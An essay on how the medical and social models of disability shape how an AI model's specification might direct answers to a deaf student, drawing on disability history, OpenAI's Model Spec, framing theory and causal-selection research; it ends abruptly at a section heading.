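# How the framing of a harm determines what an AI model should do, with the medical and social models of disability as the worked case

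## The two models of disability and how an AI specification works

The medical model and the social model are two accounts of what makes someone disabled. In the medical model, disability is a condition of a person's body or mind, to be treated, cured or managed. In the social model, barriers and attitudes in society disable people who have impairments, so those barriers and attitudes need to change. Activists and scholars have argued over the two since the 1970s. The argument now also matters to companies that build AI models, because they write down how their models should answer people, and the answer to even an ordinary request can depend on which account of disability underlies it.

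A deaf student tells an AI assistant that they can't follow their lectures and asks what to do. One helpful reply describes hearing aids, cochlear implants and microphones that a lecturer can wear to send speech straight to a hearing aid, and suggests seeing an audiologist. Another explains how to ask the university for live captions or a sign language interpreter, and offers to draft the email. Both replies can be accurate, but getting a hearing device makes sense as the main advice if the problem is that the student doesn't hear well enough, while asking for captions does if the problem is that the university teaches in a form only hearing people can use. The first reply also leaves more of the work to the student, who has an appointment, possibly a bill, and a device to get used to, whereas the second asks the university to make the arrangements.

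A good assistant could mention both suggestions, but it would have to put one first and might give one much more space than the other, and a student in a hurry may stop reading after the opening lines. The two replies use different framings. A framing is a way of describing facts that picks out what the problem is, what causes it, how bad it is and what to do about it.

### Impairment and disability

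The social model rests on a distinction between impairment and disability, two words that most people use interchangeably. The distinction comes from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation (UPIAS), a British organisation of disabled people. In November 1975 UPIAS met with the Disability Alliance, an umbrella body that wanted better state incomes for disabled people. The two groups' *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976) contains an agreed summary of that meeting and a commentary from each side. In its commentary, UPIAS defined impairment as lacking all or part of a limb, or having a defective limb, organ or mechanism of the body. It defined disability as the disadvantage or restriction that people with physical impairments suffer when society takes little or no account of them and so excludes them from mainstream activities.

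In the student's case, the hearing loss is the impairment, and being shut out of the lecture is the disability. Good captions would reduce or remove this disability without changing the impairment. A ramp would do the same for a wheelchair user at a building with steps.

The word "defective" now sounds derogatory, and some Deaf people, who think of themselves as a community with its own language, deny that they have an impairment. An impairment can be defined more neutrally as a feature of a body or mind, such as deafness or paralysis, considered apart from its social consequences. The Union's definition also covered only physical impairments, but later writers and activists extended the social model to learning disabilities and mental health conditions.

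People with mildly poor eyesight have an impairment by the Union's definition, yet in the booklet UPIAS and the Disability Alliance observed that people who wear glasses are probably no poorer than anyone else, and that society excludes them far less than it excludes people who are blind or deaf. The example shows, as the Union argued, that the amount of disability depends on how a society treats an impairment. But glasses also correct an individual's eyesight, which is the kind of remedy the medical model recommends, and they work as well as they do partly because they are cheap, common and unremarkable. So the example supports the claim that people can have an impairment without being disabled, but it gives no reason to prefer changing the surroundings over fitting a device, and a deaf student could reasonably cite it in favor of either.

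### Why the Union cared about the cause

The definition came from a practical dispute. The Disablement Income Group had already campaigned for about ten years for a comprehensive state income for disabled people, and had mostly failed. The Alliance wanted to try again with more organisations, pamphlets and experts. The Union's speakers, among them Paul Hunt and Vic Finkelstein, replied that poverty was a symptom of exclusion. Disabled children went to separate schools that did not prepare them for work. Adults could not get suitable transport or housing near a job, and employers organised work in ways that excluded them. A campaign about benefits alone would leave these causes of poverty in place. The Union said it was vital to settle the question of cause because the answer determined "where we direct our main energies". It also thought employment was a realistic alternative, because fifty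 years of technical progress had made it possible to employ even severely impaired people.

Before the meeting, the Alliance had accepted the principle that social conditions cause disability. When the Union pressed the point, the Alliance's side answered that a social scientist finds it hard to separate cause and effect here. The Union treated this as an evasion, and in that meeting it may have been one, but it is a decent objection in itself. The student misses the lecture both because of their hearing and because nobody has provided captions, and changing either would let them follow it. Which of the two counts as "the" cause depends partly on which one people are prepared to change. The interactional model starts from this idea and holds that disability results from impairment and surroundings together. The World Health Organization built its 2001 classification along similar lines.

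Two other principles from the meeting matter for an AI assistant, because it is meant to help people. Both organisations had agreed that disabled people should take control of their own lives, with advice and help from others, and that professionals and experts should commit themselves to promoting that control. The Union objected as much to who was speaking for disabled people as to the Alliance's theory. The Alliance's critics said that about thirty experts had drafted its incomes proposals before it had any arrangements for involving disabled people.

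### A label from the critics

The sociologist Mike Oliver later coined the phrase "social model". He had used a wheelchair since he was seventeen (New Politics obituary, 2019) and became the United Kingdom's first Professor of Disability Studies (Centre of Disability Studies, University of Leeds, 2019). Oliver was teaching social work students and wanted a contrast that professionals with limited knowledge of disability could grasp quickly. He turned the Union's distinction between impairment and disability into a pair of models, which he published in 1983.

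Oliver (1990), in *The Individual and Social Models of Disability*, contrasted the social model with an *individual* model rather than a medical one. He told a workshop co-organised by a research unit of the Royal College of Physicians that there was "no such thing as the medical model of disability". In the individual model, the problem of disability lies within the person and stems from the functional limitations or psychological losses that people assume disability brings. Oliver thought both claims rested on what he called the personal tragedy theory, the idea that disability is a terrible accident that strikes unlucky individuals at random. He considered medicine one large component of this outlook and preferred to speak of the "medicalisation" of disability.

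Oliver's case against medicalisation was narrower than its reputation. He thought doctors were right to treat illness, including illness in disabled people and the early, unstable stage of a disabling condition. In his view, they went wrong when they applied the same training to disability, which he regarded as a long-term social state that no one can treat or cure. They then tried to bring the patient as near to normal as possible, regardless of the pain involved, and ended up making non-medical decisions, such as where someone lives, what school they go to and whether they work. By this reasoning, a doctor who treats the student's ear infection is doing their job, but how the student gets access to lectures is mainly for the student and the university to decide. Oliver wanted doctors to stay involved but share power. He declined to set out their role in advance because that would have made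 him another expert giving instructions.

Most people went on to say "medical model" anyway, and the term still has the meaning its critics gave it. Few doctors or patients would say they believe that a disabled person is a defect in need of correction. They do hold views that a critic would call part of the medical model, but these are easier to defend. Examples are that standard diagnoses let researchers measure the health of a population and find out which treatments work, or that a person who would like to hear better has a good reason to see a specialist. "Medical or social?" is therefore a slightly loaded question to ask people writing an AI specification, because a political movement developed the social model as its own position and the medical model is largely that movement's account of what it opposed. The rival view deserves to be considered as its own supporters would state it,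 which is that some impairments are bad for people even where society treats them well.

Institutions have mixed the two models. Britain's Disability Discrimination Act 1995 defined a disabled person by their condition and its effect on normal day-to-day activities, which is the language of the medical model. It also required employers and service providers to make reasonable adjustments, which follows the social model. Under such a law, a student might need a diagnosis to get captions.

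### What a specification is

A specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. The developer uses it to train and evaluate the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec and has published versions since 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's set of principles and rules of action with the greater emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

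Adding a sentence to a specification does not by itself change how a model behaves, because a specification is not program code. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes and applies its own. Staff from research, policy, legal and other teams propose and debate the text, and dozens of people have written parts of it. The company trains its models to behave as the text describes, using different techniques for different kinds of behaviour. It then tests them, partly with scenarios designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. When a model's behaviour and the text disagree, staff treat the mismatch as a bug and change one or the other.

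Besides rules, OpenAI's specification includes short sample requests, often on a hard case near the boundary of a rule, usually with one reply that complies and one that doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply starts on the plan, while the violating reply opens with the ethics of tobacco. A model, and the public, would probably learn more about the intended treatment of disability from a similar example about the deaf student than from a paragraph on respect.

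A model's behaviour can still differ from its specification. OpenAI usually writes its specification for behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, so some of it is always aspirational. Training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when it gets a new kind of request. A developer that wrote the social model into its specification would still have to check whether deaf students were getting different answers.

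OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success has an objective test, as in mathematics, but that many requests involve values on which people disagree and have no single answer that everyone would accept as morally correct. For these, telling a capable model to be helpful is not enough. The student's request seems to be one of them. However much a model knows about microphones and a university's legal duties, it still has to decide which to put first.

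### Hard rules, firm defaults and weak defaults

A specification also has to set how firmly each instruction holds. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with the higher level. Some instructions are defaults, which the model follows unless a user or developer asks for something else. The Model Spec has two strengths of default, as well as rules that are not defaults.

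Hard rules rank highest, and no user or developer can override them. OpenAI divides them into "root" rules, which are fixed for every copy of the model, and "system" rules, which the company can vary by product or by the user's age. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, for example on helping with catastrophic or physical harm, and OpenAI tries to keep them few. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build applications on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users.

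Some defaults sit at the user level, where only an explicit instruction can override them. These include truthfulness and the rule on objectivity. OpenAI reasons that people rely on these defaults, so a hint in the conversation shouldn't change them, and an explicit request keeps any change visible. The lowest level holds what OpenAI calls guidelines, which context can change without an explicit request. For example, OpenAI takes a request to talk like a realistic pirate as lifting the guideline against swearing, even if the user never mentions swearing. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as it can at this level, to avoid being paternalistic.

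The choice of level could matter as much to the student as the choice of framing. Suppose a specification called for the model to approach disability through the social model.

- As a hard rule, this would have the assistant steer the student toward captions even after the student had said, plainly, that they wanted help choosing a hearing aid. Hardly anyone would want that.
- As a user-level default, it would put captions first until the student asked for something else, and a passing mention of an audiology appointment next week would not be enough.
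- As a guideline, it could give way at that same passing mention, and the student might never know that the advice had changed direction.

Developers also affect the answer, because their instructions outrank the user's. If a chain of hearing clinics told the model to focus on devices and a university told it to focus on adjustments to teaching, a student who asked both the same question would get different help from each.

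OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address the situation. The new edition organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds guidance on how context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and removes most of the detailed instructions on style. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, with user-level principles still open to explicit override and guidelines still weak. However, the revision moved the principle on controlling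 the side effects of the model's actions from root to user level.

The five values do not settle what to tell the student. In Newsroom America's summary, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and both a hearing aid and captions can do that. Care means, among other things, attending to the circumstances of the people affected, but it doesn't identify which circumstance matters most. Harm minimisation requires someone to decide what the harm is before an AI model can minimise it, and the two models of disability disagree about what the harm is. Worked examples could fill the gap, but Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

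### Three possible rules

When people disagree about how to frame a harm, specification writers have three main options for what to tell a model to do.

Under *adopt one*, the authors pick a framing, such as the social model, and the model answers from it by default.

Under *present several*, the model sets out the rival framings, with what each would recommend, and the person asking chooses between them.

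Under *defer to the user*, the model uses the framing that the user's words suggest. A student who writes about "my hearing problem" gets advice on devices, and one who writes about "inaccessible lectures" gets advice on captions.

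## How a framing turns the same facts into different instructions

The choice between those three rules matters only if a framing changes what a model does given the same facts. It can, because an instruction such as "minimise harm to the user" leaves some details unspecified, and a framing supplies them.

### Four gaps in "minimise harm to the user"

In *Framing*, a paper on political news, Entman (1993) listed four things a framing can do by making some aspects of a situation more noticeable than others: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war framing of American foreign news. Journalists who used it treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and favoured American support for the other side.

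Each job corresponds to something that "minimise harm to the user" leaves open.

| Job | What the instruction leaves open | Medical framing | Social framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | What the harm is | The student can't hear the lecturer | The university shuts the student out of the lecture |
| Diagnose the cause | Which condition to act on | Hearing loss | Teaching by speech alone |
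| Make a moral judgement | How bad it is, and whether anyone has failed in a duty | A misfortune, and nobody's fault | An unfair exclusion that the university should end |
| Suggest a remedy | What to do | See an audiologist, try a device | Ask for captions or an interpreter |

The first row affects what counts as success. If the assistant suggests that the student stay at home and read transcripts, this removes most of the harm when the harm is missing what the lecturer said, but makes it worse when the harm is exclusion from ordinary university life. The moral judgement matters most when something goes wrong. If the university refuses to provide captions, a model that treats the situation as a misfortune has reason to try another idea, while one that treats it as a failed duty has reason to help with a complaint.

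Entman noted that a single sentence can serve several of the four functions of framing, that many sentences serve none, and that a framing need not include all four. The five-word question "Have you seen an audiologist?" places the problem in the student's hearing and hints at a remedy without stating anything false.

Entman also thought that what a framing omits can matter as much as what it includes. Journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still leave most readers with one interpretation, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story is different from making a second interpretation equally easy to notice. An assistant that writes four paragraphs about hearing aids and then adds that some universities provide captions has mentioned the fact, but it has hardly offered the student the other framing. (Whether readers absorb the framing of a text is a separate matter,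 and Entman warned against assuming that they do.)

### Picking out "the" cause

The facts alone don't fill the gap about causes, although it looks the most factual of the four. The student's deafness and the missing captions are both necessary for the bad outcome, but people usually single out one cause. They say that lightning caused a forest fire and treat the dry leaves as background, although the fire needed the leaves too. Philosophers call this causal selection, and many have thought it unworthy of study. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) quotes John Stuart Mill, for whom the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis, who dismissed singling out one as "invidious discrimination".

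The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took the habit more seriously because courts rely on it when they decide who is liable. In *Causation in the Law*, they argued that people single out abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts as causes, over conditions that are equally necessary but ordinary. They also held that the line between a cause and a mere condition is often a matter of fact and not of legal policy, as Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers compares the principles of abnormality and choice with later work in experimental psychology and finds both principles well founded.

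In one of those experiments, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. People rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although the shortage depended on both of them.

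Blaming the professor can't be the whole explanation, because Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar pattern when they gave 3,422 people stories in which there was nobody to blame. In one, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery together, and by design only the black wire should touch it. Average agreement that the wire was the cause was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. In another, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist also approves it, and the patient recovers. People gave the doctor's decision more credit than the pharmacist's, by 3.9 to 2.5, though 3.9 is only about the middle of the scale. People seem to look for whatever departs from the normal.

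Hitchcock and Knobe use "normal" to mean a mixture of what usually happens and what ought to happen, including moral rules, an institution's policies and the way a machine or an organ should work. These standards conflict in the student's case. Most students can hear, so if most lectures have no captions, deafness is the abnormal condition by frequency. It is also abnormal by the standard of how ears usually work. But if the law or the university's own policy requires captions, their absence is the condition that breaks a rule. Hart and Honoré's principle about voluntary acts supports the same conclusion, since the way the course is taught was somebody's choice, unlike the student's deafness.

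People with different values can therefore agree on every fact and still name different causes. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about the same acts. Custom has a similar effect. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* cites evidence that people don't judge a condition to be a cause at all when it is always present, as oxygen almost always is where there is a fire. If no lecture has had captions, hardly anyone would mention that they were missing. Once most lectures have them, a lecture without them stands out, even if the student and the lecturer are the same.

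Hitchcock and Knobe argue that singling out abnormal factors as causes is useful. In their account, many factors could be changed to alter an outcome, and people call the ones that "should be manipulated" causes. Changing the abnormal factor tends to work in other, similar cases and to disturb less else. For example, an electrician who moves a misplaced red wire back only has to follow the original design, whereas one who moves the correctly placed black wire has to understand the machine.

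They admit that the habit won't always lead to the best remedy, and it can badly mislead people about disability. A student's deafness may be what is unusual in the room, but doctors may be unable to change it, or the student may not want them to, while captions could start next week. The habit also protects existing arrangements simply because they are common, which is much of what the social model's supporters object to.

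Supporters of both models can still agree on causal facts, such as that captions would help the student and repainting the lecture hall wouldn't. Woodward argues that picking out one cause is only one kind of causal judgement, and that people must be able to tell which conditions are relevant before they can select among them.

### Trying to divide the loss

One might try to avoid the dispute by measuring how much each condition contributes. The figures here are invented and give the percentage of a lecture that a student follows.

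| | No captions | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf student | 20 | 85 |
| Hearing student | 90 | 90 |

Without captions, the deaf student follows 70 points less than a hearing classmate. Being able to hear would recover all 70 points, and captions would recover 65. These add up to 135, nearly twice the loss, so they can't be the shares of the loss due to deafness and to the lack of captions. Both are large because either change makes the other almost unnecessary.

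The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, produces shares that do add up. The method is to remove the conditions one at a time, record the gain at each step, and average over the possible orders. Here there are two:

- Remove the impairment first and the student gains 70. Adding captions then gains 0.
- Add captions first and the student gains 65. Removing the impairment then gains 5.

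The impairment's share is the average of 70 and 5, which is 37.5 points. The surroundings' share is the average of 0 and 65, which is 32.5 points. On these figures, the two shares are close to equal.

Chronic pain can produce a very different split. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone in pain can do 30 per cent of a job's tasks with no adjustments and 45 per cent with flexible hours and a better chair. Without the pain they could do 90 per cent, with or without adjustments. Removing the pain first gains 60 points, and adjusting the job then adds nothing. Adjusting the job first gains 15 points, and removing the pain then adds 45. Averaging the two orders attributes 52.5 points to the pain and 7.5 to the surroundings. A model that talked only about adjustments would serve the student well, but it would leave the person in pain with three quarters of their loss.

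The student's loss is 70 points however one counts the conditions, but the shares change with the count, so they are less objective than they look. If captions require both a microphone and software, and neither helps alone, counting the two as separate conditions lowers the surroundings' total share from 32.5 to about 21.7 points and raises the impairment's to 48.3. The reverse happens if the university could provide either captions or an interpreter, and either one would bring the student to 85 but both together would do no better. Counting the lack of captions and the lack of an interpreter separately then raises the surroundings' total from 32.5 to 43.3 and lowers the impairment's to 26.7.

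Choosing a measure also brings in a framing. "Share of the lecture followed" leaves out how tiring it is to lip-read for an hour and whether the student can join the discussion. By that measure, following 85 per cent from a transcript at home is as good as following 85 per cent in the room.

### What the facts leave open

Within those limits, facts can settle how much each change would help, by a stated measure. An assistant should get that right whichever framing it uses. It would be an error, for example, to tell the person in chronic pain that a better chair would solve the problem.

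Facts of this kind can't settle who ought to make the change. Samaha (2007) argues this about the social model in *What Good Is the Social Model of Disability?* He takes the model to be the claim that disadvantage comes from a person's traits combined with their social setting. He accepts that the claim is often true and that it can dispel the assumption that a disadvantage is natural and inevitable, but he holds that it has essentially no implications for policy until someone adds a view about justice. People who accept the same table of figures could still hold different views about justice. A utilitarian might ask which change would do the most good overall, a libertarian whether anyone had wronged the student, and an egalitarian whether the student had the same standing and opportunities as everyone else.

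Samaha extends the argument to every claim about causes, so it applies to the medical model too. The university might still owe the student captions even if the impairment accounted for 69 of the 70 points. If the surroundings accounted for 69, someone would still have to explain why the university should pay.

In everyday use, people tend to combine the two claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra the Social Model of Disability* collects short statements of the social model from various organisations. The American Psychological Association's statement first claims that the environment creates the barriers, then immediately concludes that the way to address disability is to change the environment and society rather than disabled people. A specification that copied a statement like this would adopt a moral position as well as a causal one, perhaps without its writers noticing.

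### Harm in both directions, and the cheapest repair

Economists have a way to decide who should act without first deciding who caused the harm. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal, because restraining A to protect B injures A. He therefore objected to the usual approach of asking only how to restrain A. In one of his cases, noise and vibration from a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so the choice was between more doctoring and more confectionery. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

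Captions fit this description because a student who goes without them is worse off, and a university that provides them has to pay for them. The other side can also be individual people. Porter, a law professor, discusses workplace accommodations that conflict with the rights or interests of other employees. For instance, if an employer excuses a disabled worker from night shifts, a colleague may have to work more of them.

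In a longer example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a neighbouring farmer's crops. Three steers destroy $6 of crops a year, four destroy $10, and a fence costs $9 a year, so the fence is worth having for four steers but not for three. If bargaining cost nothing, the neighbours would reach the same arrangement whichever one the law made responsible for the damage, and only the division of the money would differ.

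But bargaining takes time and effort, and Coase went on to argue that the starting point can then decide the outcome. A student who has to find the right office, prove a diagnosis and negotiate with each lecturer may give up on captions, even if they would be worth far more to the student than they would cost the university. An AI assistant can reduce the student's effort by finding the right office and drafting the email.

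Under a related rule, whoever can fix the problem most cheaply should do so. Hitchcock and Knobe attribute a version of it to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the least cost. Holding that person responsible encourages them to take the precaution, which keeps down the total cost to society. In the student's case, the rule will often make the university responsible. If its video system can already produce captions, someone only has to switch them on, and other students who mishear the lecturer benefit too. For a single talk in a hired room, it may be cheaper for the student to use a clip-on microphone they already own.

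The cheapest repair isn't always fair. Samaha describes a case in which a federal court held that American banknotes violate disability law. Blind people can't readily tell the notes apart. Many other countries print notes that differ in size and texture. The government could redesign the currency, or blind people could carry electronic readers. If the readers were cheaper, a rule of choosing the cheapest repair would leave blind people to carry a device whenever they wanted to use cash, which nobody else has to do.

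Often the cheapest repair is for the disabled person to put up with more. The deaf student could sit at the front to lip-read and then read the textbook twice, which looks cheap mainly because nobody pays for the student's time. Costs also depend on earlier choices. Adding a ramp to an existing building is expensive, even when the architect could have included one for very little, so the rule can reward an owner for having ignored wheelchair users.

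Separating who makes the repair from who pays for it softens these objections. The student could choose a device, for example, and the university could buy it. But deciding who pays still requires a view about justice. For an assistant, the rule is probably most useful for deciding what to do first. If the next lecture is tomorrow morning, the quickest and cheapest fix may well be the student's own microphone, and the assistant can suggest it without implying that the student should have to manage that way all year.

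### Six tools that nobody built

A framing also affects what information people collect before making a decision. In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) explored this by designing hypothetical AI tools to help patients and clinicians set priorities for care and to find relevant evidence for officials who assess government benefits claims. Their example users were people with spinal cord injuries who use wheelchairs or other mobility aids.

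They designed each tool three times, once each under the medical, social and relational models of disability. The relational model treats disability as something people experience through their relationships, and as a political identity they can organise around. In the social model they used, disability arises from a person and their environment together, so it is close to the interactional model.

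| Tool and model | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Health care, medical | Medical records, wearable devices, home sensors, patients' reports of their conditions | Evidence of impairments, to guide treatment and rehabilitation |
| Health care, social | Medical records, wearable devices and home sensors, plus reports of barriers, environmental sensors, images, video and infrastructure reports | Specific barriers in the person's surroundings, to guide assistive devices and access improvements |
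| Health care, relational | Health and social services records, evidence from advocacy organisations, patients' reports of their support | Unmet needs, with services that could meet them |
| Benefits, medical | Medical records, application forms, commissioned expert assessments | Medical evidence that matches the legal criteria |
| Benefits, social | Professional assessments of functioning, home and environmental sensors, medical records, claimants' reports of barriers | Barriers to work and daily life, as evidence of need |
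| Benefits, relational | Health and social services records, social work assessments, claimants' reports of their support | Gaps in resources that money could help fill |

Nobody built the tools, so there are no error rates to compare, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues argue from two imagined people. One has a diagnosis of chronic pain but meets few obstacles in daily life with medication and good support. A tool based on the medical model would count this person as disabled, while one based on the social model might find little disability. The other has severe arthritis and struggles anywhere that demands a lot of movement, but lacks a diagnosis that meets the official definition. The medical tool would miss this person, who could then lose access to money and services.

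Whether these results are errors depends on the definition. By its own standard, the medical tool classified both people correctly, since one has a qualifying diagnosis and the other doesn't. A developer who tested it against medical records could find it highly accurate and never learn that the person with arthritis had gone without help. The social tool looks at how well people cope, so if the person with chronic pain copes well because benefits pay for their support, it could make the damaging mistake of producing evidence for stopping those benefits. It might also be more intrusive, because it is the only one of the three benefits tools that would use sensors in claimants' homes.

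Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend none of the three models and think it would be inappropriate for an AI tool to decide eligibility itself. They also point out that gaps in existing data can rule out a design. If health records contain nothing about people's homes or workplaces, nobody can build the social version until someone collects that information. Records of missing kerb ramps can't help assess a first claim if the agency keeps them only for people who already receive benefits.

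A chat assistant usually has no such records to search, only what the student types, including answers to its questions. Questions about how severe the hearing loss is will soon give it enough detail to compare hearing aids, while questions about how the lecturer teaches and whether the room has a screen will soon give it enough to write to the university. After a few such questions, the framing the model began with will seem like the obvious one, because the student has supplied only facts relevant to that framing.

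## The case for writing the social model into a specification

If a specification does not mention disability, the assistant will probably approach the deaf student with whichever framing was most common in its training. Supporters of the social model therefore argue that silence is not neutral and that the developer should adopt one framing openly. They argue that the medical framing has been used to justify grave harm to disabled people, and that an AI system helps to entrench it by repeating it to very many users. They conclude that a specification should tell the assistant to explain the problem in terms of barriers by default.

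### What the medical framing has justified

From the nineteenth century, authorities in many Western countries shut disabled people away in often squalid and abusive institutions, on the grounds that they were abnormal. At one American institution, researchers fed children radioactive oatmeal without their consent. American states forcibly sterilised disabled people into the 1970s. The Supreme Court approved the practice in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) and has never overturned that decision.

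Gentler treatment often aimed to make disabled people as much like everyone else as possible, an aim critics call normalisation. After a congress of educators in Milan declared in 1880 that speech was superior to signing, many schools banned deaf children from signing.

Someone could accept that deafness is a condition of the ear without supporting these policies, which also depended on the belief that a disabled life is worth less or that experts may decide how disabled people live. Supporters of the social model reply that these beliefs have usually gone together. Entman's account of framing helps explain why, since a diagnosis of the cause can bring a moral judgement and a remedy with it. The history is a good reason to stop a model from treating disabled people as defective, but a much weaker reason to stop it from mentioning an audiologist.

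In 2023 a disability scholar proposed building that distinction into the vocabulary by renaming the medical model the "normalization model". The old name makes all medical care look suspect, although some disabled people want treatment for pain or other problems and benefit from it. It also puts the blame on doctors, when teachers, employers, parents and strangers press disabled people to act normal too. Under the new name, care that a disabled person chooses for their own purposes would fit within the social model and could be a matter of justice. In Flint, Michigan, for example, lead in the water poisoned thousands of children, most of them Black, who now need treatment for its effects.

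Specification writers would do better to target "normalisation" than "the medical model". They could tell a model not to assume that anyone wants to look or act normal, and still let it explain hearing aids. But in a chat, it is hard to separate normalisation from other kinds of help. A hearing aid restores some hearing and also makes the wearer more like other people. Someone who asks how to hide a stammer in a job interview wants help seeming normal, possibly for a sensible reason. The proposal counts normalisation as harmful even when the disabled person has internalised the pressure to be normal. A model that applied this to the job applicant would override their judgement about their own life.

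### Why an AI model might make it worse

A doctor who sees only impairments affects their own patients, who may hear something different from the next doctor, but a popular AI model can give much the same framing to everyone who asks. Supporters can add that the medical framing already has plenty of advocates. A person losing their hearing will probably meet an audiologist but may never meet anyone who knows what their university or employer owes them. Starting with barriers by default would also help counter the habit of treating whatever is unusual as the cause.

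This part of the argument assumes that repeated framings affect what people believe or do, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that AI systems repeat the medical framing.

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications about algorithms and disabled people. They identified 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 themes. Many of these harms have little to do with models of disability. For example, a wheelchair user's computer failed to recognise their face at login but recognised their cat, and a delivery platform gave a driver with endometriosis no way to avoid bumpy roads that made her condition worse.

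Other examples are closer to the deaf student's case. In one of the studies Wang and colleagues reviewed, a chatbot wrote a story in which friends tell a boy called Tom that he can't play basketball because he is in a wheelchair, although wheelchair basketball is a Paralympic sport. Participants in that study suspected that the chatbot was working from the medical model. Wang and colleagues also point out that a fact-checking system trained on academic papers may simply repeat the views of medical institutions. For example, autistic people predominantly regard applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that rewards children for approved behaviour, as harmful, while mainstream medical opinion does not.

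The review's most relevant claim is that "legitimization of the medical model" is a harm in itself. Wang and colleagues argue that the medical model forces disabled people to see themselves as inferior, abnormal and in need of fixing, and that a system can spread it without mentioning it, for instance if the system is built to detect "abnormal" behaviour. To support the claim about how disabled people see themselves, they cite the proposal to rename the medical model, though that proposal's main point was that the old name confuses normalisation with useful care.

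### Could the review have found against the social model?

Wang and colleagues searched the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, for publications from 2019 to 2023 that contained "disability", a term for AI, and either "harm" or "bias". They limited the search mainly to venues on technology ethics, accessibility and how people use computers, and added a few publications from elsewhere. Of the 423 results, they discarded 150 that barely mentioned disability, 160 with little on algorithmic harms, 29 with both problems and 8 that lacked detail.

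In the remaining 76 papers, the team looked for comments by disabled participants or researchers that connected an algorithmic system with disabled people's wellbeing, and sorted these using an existing taxonomy of harms. The papers seldom named a category, so the labels depend on interpretation. One author did the labelling and grouping, and the team did not try to agree on the labels because they thought conflicting readings were informative. In an earlier version with the same title, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2024) explained that they created new categories when a pattern did not fit the taxonomy. The medical model was one of these new categories.

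This method probably could not have produced a result against the social model. The papers discarded in the earlier version include some on AI in assistive technology that did not analyse its risks at length, so a paper about a device that its users simply liked would probably have been discarded too. The idea that the medical model is harmful came from disability studies. Nobody compared people given advice about treatment with people given advice about barriers.

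In some entries, the harm is instead that people got too little of what the medical model recommends. Wang and colleagues include late autism diagnoses among women and insurance that doesn't cover AI-based assistive tools. They also warn against reading the review's counts as real-world rates. A specification writer could use the review to collect test cases, but it doesn't show whether an assistant that starts with barriers would do less harm than one that starts with treatment.

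### What the UN Convention adds

International law also supports the case. The United Nations adopted the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* in 2006, and most countries have ratified it. Its stated purpose is to ensure that disabled people enjoy all human rights fully and equally.

This supplies the view about justice that Samaha thought the social model lacked. If the student has an equal right to education, the university has a reason to provide captions. Scholars have drawn from the treaty a human rights model of disability, in which disabled people are entitled to take part in society because they are people, without anyone first having to settle whether their bodies are normal.

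*Article 1 Purpose* (Kakoullis and Ikehara, 2018), a legal commentary, describes the Convention's first article as a shift from the medical model to the social model. The article does seem to move in that direction, but its wording is closer to the interactional model. Under Article 1, persons with disabilities "include" people with long-term impairments that "in interaction with various barriers" may hinder their full participation in society. The preamble calls disability "an evolving concept" and attributes it to the same interaction. UPIAS made a stronger claim, defining disability as something society does to people who have impairments. A specification writer who cited the Convention as authority for that claim would be misreading the Convention.

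The rest of the treaty is mixed in the same way. It requires governments both to remove barriers and to provide rehabilitation and the health services people need because of their disabilities. So it supports a rule that an assistant should never leave out the student's rights, but it gives no reason to put the audiologist second.

The Convention also has limited force. It binds governments, not AI companies, and the US Senate declined to ratify it in 2012. Critics from poorer countries argue that a right to participate can mean little to people who face hunger or war.

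### The mere-difference view

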